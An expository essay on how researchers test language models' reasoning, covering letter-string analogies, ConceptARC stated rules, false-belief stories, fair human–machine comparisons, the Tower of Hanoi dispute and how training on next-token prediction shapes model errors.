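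One of the four tests was a new set of three-by-three grids of digits, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture test psychologists use to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A simple grid might have the rows 1 3 5, 2 4 6 and 3 5 ?, with 7 as the answer. GPT-3 outscored the average of 40 students on every type of grid, though the best student solved them all. It also beat the average of 57 students on letter strings and did about as well as people on most sets of word analogies. People were clearly better than GPT-3 at deciding which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

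Besides the total scores, the paper reported that problems hard for people also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.39 across types of digit grid and 0.70 across types of letter string. Webb and his co-authors concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to find analogies in problems it had not been trained to solve.

The letter strings invite another explanation. GPT-3 had met the alphabet in its usual order countless times, and it might continue a familiar sequence without working out how the first pair of strings is related. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this by changing the alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they moved between 2 and 20 letters out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols. Suppose, for example, that e and m trade places:

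a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z

In the problem, a b c d now changes to a b c m, and the model has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter has again moved one step, because m follows d in this alphabet. Since e follows l, the correct answer is i j k e. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m, so a wrong answer can also suggest how the model reached it.

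Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse on the altered ones. The results were mostly the same for altered versions of the digit grids and the stories.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, had already tried a harder change, shuffling the whole alphabet and making the letters move two steps instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10 per cent on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the original problems. The two exceptions were deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order, where every letter of the answer is already in the question. GPT-3 failed when it had to find a new letter at a given place in the unfamiliar alphabet.

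That detail fits the explanation that Webb and his co-authors gave in their reply. Moving two steps on from r in a shuffled alphabet requires finding r and counting, and language models were known to count badly, so they might have understood the analogy and still picked the wrong letter. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) tested this on a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It often wrote code to look up the positions of letters without being told to. It matched people when it used code, but did significantly worse than they did without it. Of its mistakes, 46 per cent followed some other valid rule, compared with 39 per cent of human mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

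The reply's experiment is well designed, because help with counting should not be enough for a system that cannot recognise the analogy. But the instructions without code told GPT-4 to give only its answer, while those with code let it reason at length first, which it usually did. Some of the gain may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning. The reply also tested GPT-4, whereas the original claim concerned GPT-3. For GPT-3, the best evidence is a check by Hodel and West, who gave it the shuffled alphabet with single steps. It kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy on all but one type of problem. They took this as proof that it could handle the new alphabet, but a model could pass that check and still have lost more than half its accuracy because of the alphabet alone.

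The human results also differ between studies. Hodel and West's students did equally well with one step and two, but Webb and his co-authors' online participants found two steps harder. This may be partly because only the students had seen an example that introduced the strange alphabet.

Both sides eventually accepted that the altered alphabet hurt the models, but they disagreed about which part of the task was responsible. Webb and colleagues argue that abilities that occur together in people, such as counting and analogy, need not occur together in a machine. Hodel and West reject comparison with people as a way to measure the ability. They point out that adults would outscore children on these problems, yet nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new ones. In their own study, they used the students' scores only to confirm that the altered problems were fair.

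These failure rates are out of date, because reasoning models routinely write out their steps and many can run code. Researchers can still test these models with the altered alphabets, because an item that makes the memorised answer wrong is useful however good the model is.

### Asking for the rule

The analogy studies inferred a model's method from its pattern of right and wrong answers. Another approach is to ask the model what rule it followed. A group including Mitchell did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles related to the ARC puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The ConceptARC puzzles are deliberately easy, and each is built around one of sixteen concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

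*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 was far behind people on these puzzles. Two years later, at least one model had closed the gap in accuracy. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models from that year on 480 ConceptARC problems. OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for people in an earlier study. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55 per cent.

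The researchers also asked for the rule in words and sorted the rules by hand into three classes. Intended rules used the idea behind the puzzle, unintended rules fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was instead to sort the values that occur least often and return the second smallest. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer.

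| | Correct answers with the intended rule | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People (rules that could be classified) | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Two of the models gave the intended rule for a little over 70 per cent of their correct answers, and people did so for about 90 per cent of theirs. Judged on accuracy alone, o3 would have ranked slightly ahead of people. Using the intended rule matters for new puzzles, because a rule about the rarest value will fail when the middle colour is not the second smallest of the rarest ones. For another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. That rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids, so no score on them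 could have shown that it wasn't the intended one.

The human figure is uncertain because, for 18.8 per cent of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, the human figure would fall to 74 per cent, about the same as the models'. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap may well be smaller than the one in the table. Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85 per cent of the time on average.

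The study also showed people the puzzles as coloured pictures but gave them to the models as lists of numbers, in which 0 stood for black, 1 for blue and so on. A person who saw only numbers might notice numerical patterns too, and Beger and colleagues say that nobody has tested this. This difference in format limits what the study shows about how minds and models differ. It matters less to the study's main argument that high scores on these same lists of numbers had led others to credit models with human-like abstraction.

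A stated rule is useful only if it is related to how the model reached its answer. People often give sincere but wrong accounts of their own reasoning, and a model could produce its grid one way and then write a plausible rule for it. The researchers therefore checked whether each rule described the grid the model had produced. It did in 98 per cent of cases for o3, 92 per cent for Claude and 94 per cent for Gemini. Cases in which the grid was wrong are the most informative, because many rules lead to the right grid, but a rule is much less likely to match the model's particular mistake by chance.

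This makes the rules good evidence about the answers they came with. It does not show that the rule caused the answer, since the model could have found the grid first and then fitted the rule to it. The rule can also change between runs. When the team ran 48 of the problems three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. Mitchell's keynote calls stated rules a first approximation to an explanation, which seems about right.

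Researchers can also use a model's stated rule to design an experiment that does not assume the statement is accurate. Many of the unintended rules relied on the size of the colour numbers, for example by treating the colour numbered 8 as larger than the one numbered 3. If models use the numbers this way, rather than as arbitrary labels, replacing the digits with symbols such as ! and & should lower their accuracy. In a preliminary test, the team made this substitution in the original ARC puzzles, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 per cent in another. The drop shows that the format matters, but not that numerical rules are the reason, because it could also come from the model's greater familiarity with grids of digits.

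ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and newer models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles for the same sixteen ideas, each with ten test grids instead of three. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A solver that found the right rule and applied it carefully would get all ten. With only one test grid per puzzle, many of these unreliable solutions would have counted as successes.

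### Stories about other people's beliefs

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. In one common version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. Psychologists then ask what Sam thinks is in the bag. Young children tend to answer "popcorn", because they do not yet separate what Sam believes from what is true.

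Hagendorff and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3 struggled with such stories. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a version released in November 2022 solved more than 90 per cent of his. Within weeks Tomer Ullman of Harvard University showed how fragile this success was by making small changes that reversed the right answer. When the bag was transparent, for instance, Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

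Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, had much stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks came in eight forms: a story with a false belief, three similar stories in which the character knows the truth, and the same four with the contents and the label exchanged. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task, so it would fail if it always answered with the label or always with the contents. The November 2022 model now passed 20 per cent of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75 per cent, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier studies. The stricter design removed most of the first result but still left evidence of a large improvement from one model to the next.

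In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly on stories about a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact, while Llama 2 did better than people. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that Llama 2 understood embarrassment better than GPT-4 did.

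Follow-up tests reversed that interpretation. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include this information when asked whether the speaker knew the crucial fact, but it answered well when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. The researchers also wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and found that Llama 2 favoured "didn't know" whatever the story implied. That was always the right answer in the original test. GPT-4's original score was therefore too low and Llama 2's too high, for reasons that had little to do with understanding a faux pas.

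Even a carefully controlled result can be interpreted in more than one way. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott and his colleagues found that GPT-3's answers were sensitive to what a character knew, though less so than people's. In *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, Trott (2023) writes that this could mean either that the model had the beginnings of a theory of mind or that the test was a poor measure of one. He prefers to use such results to study people. Because GPT-3 had learned only from text, its score estimates how much of this sensitivity a learner could acquire from language alone.

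These results all concern models released by 2023. If a model from 2025 or 2026 answered every classic story correctly, that would show little, because the stories and Ullman's changes to them are now on the internet.

### Tests made for someone else

In all of this research, test items may have leaked into the training data. Hodel and West argue that nobody can claim a model solved a new kind of problem without ruling out such leaks, and when they asked ChatGPT for examples of letter-string problems, it supplied some. Writing new items helps, but a model may still adapt the answer to a similar old one. Changing the problem so that the old answer becomes wrong, as Ullman did with the transparent bag, is safer. Whether the model has seen the original then matters little, since remembering it can only lower the model's score.

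A test may also measure one thing in a person and another in a model. Psychologists trust a puzzle as a test because people who do well on it tend to do well on other tasks, and that evidence comes entirely from people. A person who passes a written law exam can probably also follow a conversation about a legal case, but a model's abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

Researchers who study animals have faced this difficulty for more than a century. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test of whether dogs know that hidden objects still exist. An experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves it out of sight, leaves the treat in a new place and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the treat, and researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden things. Later work showed that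 the dogs were following the container. Researchers then built several tasks without this distraction, which now suggest that dogs do have the ability. They trusted this conclusion once different tasks gave the same result.

The same discipline also guards against crediting a model with too much, as people did with Clever Hans. Some researchers credited image-recognition networks with human-like vision because the networks can match or beat people at naming objects in photographs. But the networks were relying largely on surface features such as texture, and changes too slight for a person to notice can make them fail badly. Few people would have thought to test for this, since few would mistake one object for another because of its texture. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that the rival explanations worth testing in a model are often ones that would sound absurd for a human being.

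Babies cannot describe their reasoning, so developmental psychologists have to rely on controls, as in the dispute over the circle on the hill. Language models describe their reasoning fluently whether or not the description is accurate, so experiments on them need similar controls, such as replacing digits with symbols in the test of GPT-5.2. Animal and infant research offers less help with leaked tests, because its subjects have not read the earlier studies.

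Different mechanisms can still produce the same behaviour. Webb and colleagues took the similar pattern of errors in people and models as a sign of a similar process. Hodel and West suggest instead that people write fewer correct solutions to complex analogies because they find them hard, so a model that learns from their writing gets less practice. Both accounts predict the similar errors. An experimenter could distinguish them with problems that are hard for people but common in text, or easy for people but rare in text.

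Recordings of a model's internal activity can further narrow the possible explanations of its behaviour. Mondorf and colleagues compared the activity that different puzzles produced and found that the puzzles grouped mainly by what happens to the objects, such as moving, removing or recolouring them, and much less by ideas like "inside and outside". Puzzles that involved moving objects often produced similar activity even when their rules were quite different. The models had apparently learned abstractions that hold across many puzzles, but not the ones people had used to organise the test. The models' answers alone would not have revealed this grouping, but similar activity does not show that a model uses the grouping to solve the puzzles.

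## When a failure may be the test's fault

When GPT models failed at analogies in an altered alphabet, Webb and colleagues replied that the models might have understood the analogy but been unable to count. Replies like this rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. They may be right, but they are easy to make about any failure.

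The reasoning behind it comes from work on people. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. But to search, a baby must also remember the toy and coordinate the movements needed to uncover it and pick it up. A baby who knows the toy is there but can't do these things will also fail. So the failure is evidence against the baby's understanding only if babies of that age can do everything else the test requires. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that many later researchers think babies understand hidden objects much earlier than Piaget believed but can't yet meet the test's other demands.

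Suppose a system without the ability always fails, and let d be the probability that a system with the ability fails anyway because of the test's other demands. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system lacks the ability by 1/d. If d is 0.05, the odds rise twentyfold. If d is 0.8, they rise by a quarter, so the failure is weak evidence. People who disagree about whether a test was fair mostly disagree about the size of d.

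### Fair comparisons between people and machines

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should make the same allowances for machines that they make for infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, and staring doesn't require them to control their hands. Firestone recommends "species-fair" tests of this sort and describes three ways to design them. His examples come from networks that classify images.

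One way to compare a machine with people more fairly is to give it human limitations. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make a network call a cat a dog, and some researchers took this as proof that networks and people process images very differently. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks if the picture first passed through a model of the human retina. These changes added features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly tended to make the same mistake.

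Researchers can also test people under the machine's limitations. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person would describe one such pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a low standard, but the result shows that the fixed list accounts for part of the difference between people's answers and the network's.

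Sometimes different kinds of subject need different test materials, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money. In one study, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy fell abruptly. The accuracy of networks declined gradually. But the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people, and when another team chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy also fell abruptly. This removed the evidence for a larger difference in how people and networks recognise objects, though the two still relied on different parts of the picture.

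### Practice for people, none for the models

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" nests one subject and its verb ("man" and "holds") inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested this ability in four versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. When the inner subject and verb were next to each other, the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural.

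The human data in the comparison came from an earlier experiment by Lakretz and other colleagues, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students in Milan read sentences one word at a time and reported any violation they noticed. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed whether they had answered correctly. Even so, they did only marginally better than chance on the hardest inner verb (p = 0.028).

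People had received guidance, but GPT-2 had no instructions, practice or feedback. Andrew Lampinen pointed out this mismatch in 2023 and gave language models a prompt with a few examples to match that guidance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the ones people had been given.

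The examples may have taught the models the pattern rather than revealed an ability they already had. The same could be true of the students, who had much more practice. Prompting the models with examples that contain no nesting can help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the original results no longer support the words "unlike humans".

The comparison had other weaknesses. The students were tested in Italian and GPT-2 in English. The students had to notice a violation, while the experimenters only checked which verb GPT-2 made more probable. Up to two-thirds of the sentences the students read contained a violation of some kind, so a student who answered "incorrect" whenever in doubt could have caught more than half of the violations without following the grammar.

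### One pair of sentences, two measurements

Researchers have disagreed about how to test models on simpler grammar. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy, absence of response stability, and a yes-response bias* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reports that GPT models were often wrong when asked whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models also changed their answers when asked again and tended to say yes. People did much better. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They used the same materials to build matched pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and found that models usually gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

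A single pair is enough to show how both results can be true. Take "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A language model gives a sentence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two sentences begin in the same way, so the first two factors cancel, and the ratio of their probabilities is

[P(has | Every child) / P(have | Every child)] × [P(studied | Every child has) / P(studied | Every child have)].

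Suppose a model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" 0.002, then gives "studied" 0.01 after "has" and 0.008 after "have". The grammatical sentence, with "has", is then about 19 times (15 × 1.25) as probable as the ungrammatical one.

Now suppose a researcher shows the same model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks it to reply with the number of the better one. The score depends on the probabilities the model gives "1" and "2" after this longer text. To answer correctly, the model has to interpret the request, compare the sentences and connect the result to a number. If it tends to answer "2" to such questions, it might fail when sentence 1 is better, giving "2" a probability of 0.55 and "1" only 0.40. Both measurements use the same weights, but they test different things. The researcher can check for the habit by swapping the sentences and seeing whether the model still answers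 "2", which would mean it is responding to position rather than grammar.

Yes-or-no questions can hide the same knowledge. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.7 for the incorrect one. It ranks the two correctly, but its answer to both is "yes", so it scores no better than chance.

Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied this effect more generally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They tested grammar, word prediction, analogies and problems with a tempting wrong answer, each in harder and easier formats. Models scored lower on the harder formats, and the gap was widest for models with fewer weights or less training data. A smaller model may therefore seem to lack an ability it has, because the test format is too hard for it. Researchers who train small models from scratch, for example to see whether they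 can learn impossible languages, have good reason to score them by the probabilities they assign.

The same thing can happen outside grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative endings.

Some linguists reject the method, arguing that assigning a probability isn't a language task because the result is just a number that researchers interpret. Probability is also different from grammaticality. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but very improbable, and an ungrammatical sentence made of common words could easily be more probable. Matched pairs control for most of this because the two sentences share nearly all their words. But they are a lenient test, since a model passes a pair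 if it assigns the right sentence even a slightly higher probability.

Millière and Rathkopf side with Hu and Frank. They call a demand "auxiliary" if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. Answering questions about sentences meets both conditions if the ability under study is keeping track of grammar. It would not meet the second if the researcher wanted to know whether a model could correct a pupil's essay, because correcting an essay involves judging sentences. Dentella and her co-authors had found a real weakness in how models answer questions about sentences, but this was poor evidence about how well the models' predictions follow grammar.

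### Room to work, and the Tower of Hanoi

A student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it with pencil and paper, and language models show a similar effect. Ku and colleagues report that when models choose between gambles, they almost always take the one with the highest expected value if they can write out their reasoning first. When they can't, their choices are erratic and sometimes ignore the probabilities.

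Extra computation can also help a model without any extra writing. Huginn-0125, an experimental model from 2025, can pass its internal activity through the same layers many times before it produces a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled the blank in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps, but has to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big". After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights stayed the same, so the early mistake shows only that it had not yet done enough computation.

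The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that the experimenters could make larger step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

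2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 127 moves for 7 discs and 1,023 for 10. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listing an AI model, Claude Opus, as co-author. It objected that the models had to write out every move, and that long solutions would not fit within their output limit. It also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of characters must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. This is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three characters, but the study counted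 these cases as failures. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. For those items d is 1, so a failure is not evidence about the model's ability.

The output limit explains less. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a 10-disc solution needs roughly 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong on the 10-disc puzzle after about 100 moves, long before it could have reached that limit.

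All-or-nothing scoring may be a better explanation for part of the collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and the moves are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

With p at 0.999, the chance of a perfect solution is 88 per cent for 7 discs, 36 per cent for 10 and under 2 per cent for 12. The score collapses even though the model is equally reliable at every move. This calculation doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, so something else was probably affecting them too.

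In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of Apple's tests. They let reasoning models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few steps at a time, which removed the problem of output length, but the models still struggled at around 8 discs. When the team used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi failure therefore largely remained in a fairer test, while the River Crossing failure came from including unsolvable puzzles.

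Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 discs. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, but they could have remembered it, since textbooks and websites have printed that program for decades. Apple's study is better evidence that these 2025 models could not reliably carry out a long procedure than that they could not reason.

### Which excuses count

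Suppose a model fails ten tests of planning, and a defender blames a different demand each time, such as confusing instructions, an unfamiliar format or the length of the answer. The defender has in effect set d close to 1 for every test, so no failure can count against the claim that the model can plan. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence allows this because it refers to what a system could do "under ideal conditions", which could include a prompt that contains the answer unless the allowed prompts are restricted.

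An excuse for a failure can be tested if it depends on a demand that an experimenter can remove. For example, a model that fails only because of counting should succeed when it gets help with counting, and one that fails only because the task is unfamiliar should succeed after seeing a few examples. The defence based on output length led to a prediction of this kind about the Tower of Hanoi, and the prediction mostly failed. But the help must not replace the ability being tested. One way to check this is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability, such as a much weaker model. If that system also passes, the new test is too easy to count as evidence.

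A language model can fail a test because of a demand that wouldn't trouble a person. Counting a few places along an alphabet is trivial for adults who can look back at the page, but a language model may fail at it. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a test has made an extra demand on a system if the failure is caused by parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. Researchers may need to look inside the network to apply this criterion. In small networks trained on modular addition (adding as on a clock face), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a general procedure for adding could already be present while memorised answers still interfered with it. Test scores improved once further training had removed the memorised answers. Such evidence can also mislead, because a pattern that researchers find inside a network may contribute little to what the network does.

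Researchers should also make the same allowances for people and machines. Linguists generally blame people's trouble with deeply nested sentences on limited memory rather than missing grammar, but GPT-2's trouble with them led to doubts about its grammar. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner calls the general error "anthropofabulation", scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two consistent positions. If a model's grammatical errors come from interference between its internal processes, researchers can discount them as they discount people's slips. If people's knowledge of grammar is closer to their actual behaviour than linguists have assumed, people's errors should count against them too.

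Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly, readily using it to question a model's successes but seldom its failures. The two philosophers attribute this to a reasonable fear of anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human abilities into machines, but they warn against replacing that habit with an anthropocentric bias. One form of this bias, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a model has an ability, even when it succeeds, because it gets its answers in a different way from people. A network with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person has ever used that procedure, whereas a network that has only stored a huge table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table.

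In the ConceptARC study, it would be chauvinism to mark down a model's stated rule merely because it differs from the human one, but fair to mark it down for failing on new puzzles. The study also found that scoring only the finished grids could underestimate the models. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they solved few of them, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then misjudged something like the size of the grid.

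Some failures persist even when researchers make every reasonable allowance. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. In the 1970s researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar. Firestone also gives an example from machines. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks chose between the same two answers as people, and the shapes were easy to see. On one version of the problem, people needed 6 examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone grants that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability in networks of that design, but few superficial explanations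 remain.

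## Predicting behaviour from the training task

Researchers designed most of the tests described so far for people, babies or animals. Such tests can miss a weakness that nobody would look for in a person. Researchers can also choose tests by asking what problem shaped a system and working out which tasks should therefore be hard for it. Psychologists call this method rational analysis, and John Anderson set it out in 1990.

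Anderson described a problem by the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and the limits on its computation. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied this scheme to language models. The goal in training is to predict the next token, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of the transformer. They call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal. They compare the problems they looked for in language models to human back pain. The mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, and walking on two strains it. Similarly, a language model that decodes a cipher uses machinery that training adjusted for predicting internet text.

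Ku and colleagues think the method suits language models because researchers know the training objective exactly, whereas biologists have to infer what a trait evolved for. Researchers know less about the training data, which serve as the model's environment. McCoy's team didn't have the companies' training data, so they estimated how common a task is from public collections of web text, and how common a sentence is from the probability that GPT-2 assigns to it.

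Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took a very different approach in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023). They gave an early version of GPT-4 a wide range of unusual requests, such as a proof in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and argued from its answers that it showed the beginnings of general intelligence. Demonstrations like these are good evidence that a model can do something nobody expected, but a poor guide to where it will fail, because the requests reflect what people find impressive. McCoy and his co-authors add that many tasks have one right answer and countless wrong ones, so a model will look human when it succeeds, however it gets its answers. Bubeck's paper did discuss failures that come from predicting one word at a time, but McCoy objects that researchers seldom take this kind of prediction into account when they choose their tests.

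### How a common sentence can beat the right one

When a model has to choose an output for a given input, Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the input fits that output. The second is the prior, the probability of the output as a piece of text, without regard to the input.

Take an invented message in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "mole" becomes "zbyr" and "moon" becomes "zbba". The message ends in "zbyr", so it says "Dogs howl at the mole". A perfect decoder would give "moon" a likelihood of zero, and it would make no difference that dogs in books usually howl at the moon. But a neural network's estimates are seldom exactly zero. Suppose the model's likelihoods favour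 "mole" by 100 to 1, while its prior favours the sentence with "moon" by 1,000 to 1. Then

P(moon | message) / P(mole | message) = (1/100) × (1,000/1) = 10.

The model favours "moon" by 10 to 1, although the evidence in the message points clearly to "mole". With more training on this cipher, its likelihoods might favour "mole" by 100,000 to 1, and the model would then favour the right answer by 100 to 1.

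Bayes' rule holds for any coherent set of probabilities, so predictions about language models require a further assumption, that a network's likelihoods are imprecise. If they are, a model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. It should also do better at common tasks than at equally simple rare ones, because more training on a task makes the likelihoods more precise. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the answer, since networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble familiar ones.

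### Five models and eleven tasks

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The 11 tasks included reversing a list of words, counting, forming acronyms, sorting and decoding ciphers. Most of these have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. For the tasks that used sentences, the most probable sentences came from a news service. The researchers had another model make these less probable by swapping in unlikely words that kept the grammar intact, then shuffled the words of the new sentences to make the least probable versions. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

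GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of rot-13 messages when the answer was a common sentence and 13 per cent when it was a shuffled one. It showed similar gaps on other tasks.

| GPT-4's task | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 (ordinary or shuffled sentence) | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words (ordinary or improbable result) | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it (ordinary or improbable result) | 83% | 2% |
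| Count the letters in a list (30 or 29 letters) | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's code (usual or rare version) | 42% | 23% |

Rot-13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as rot-12, because people use it to hide the solutions to puzzles. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3 per cent with every other shift. A person who can decode a shift of 13 can presumably decode one of 12. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this when the likelihoods carry almost no information, so that the output depends almost entirely on the prior. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but it also did unusually well at 13.

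The subtler prediction about inputs also held. Input probability had little effect on most tasks, but a large effect when models had to give a public figure's date of birth. Nobody can work out a date of birth from a name, so a model cannot generalise to names that were rare in its training data.

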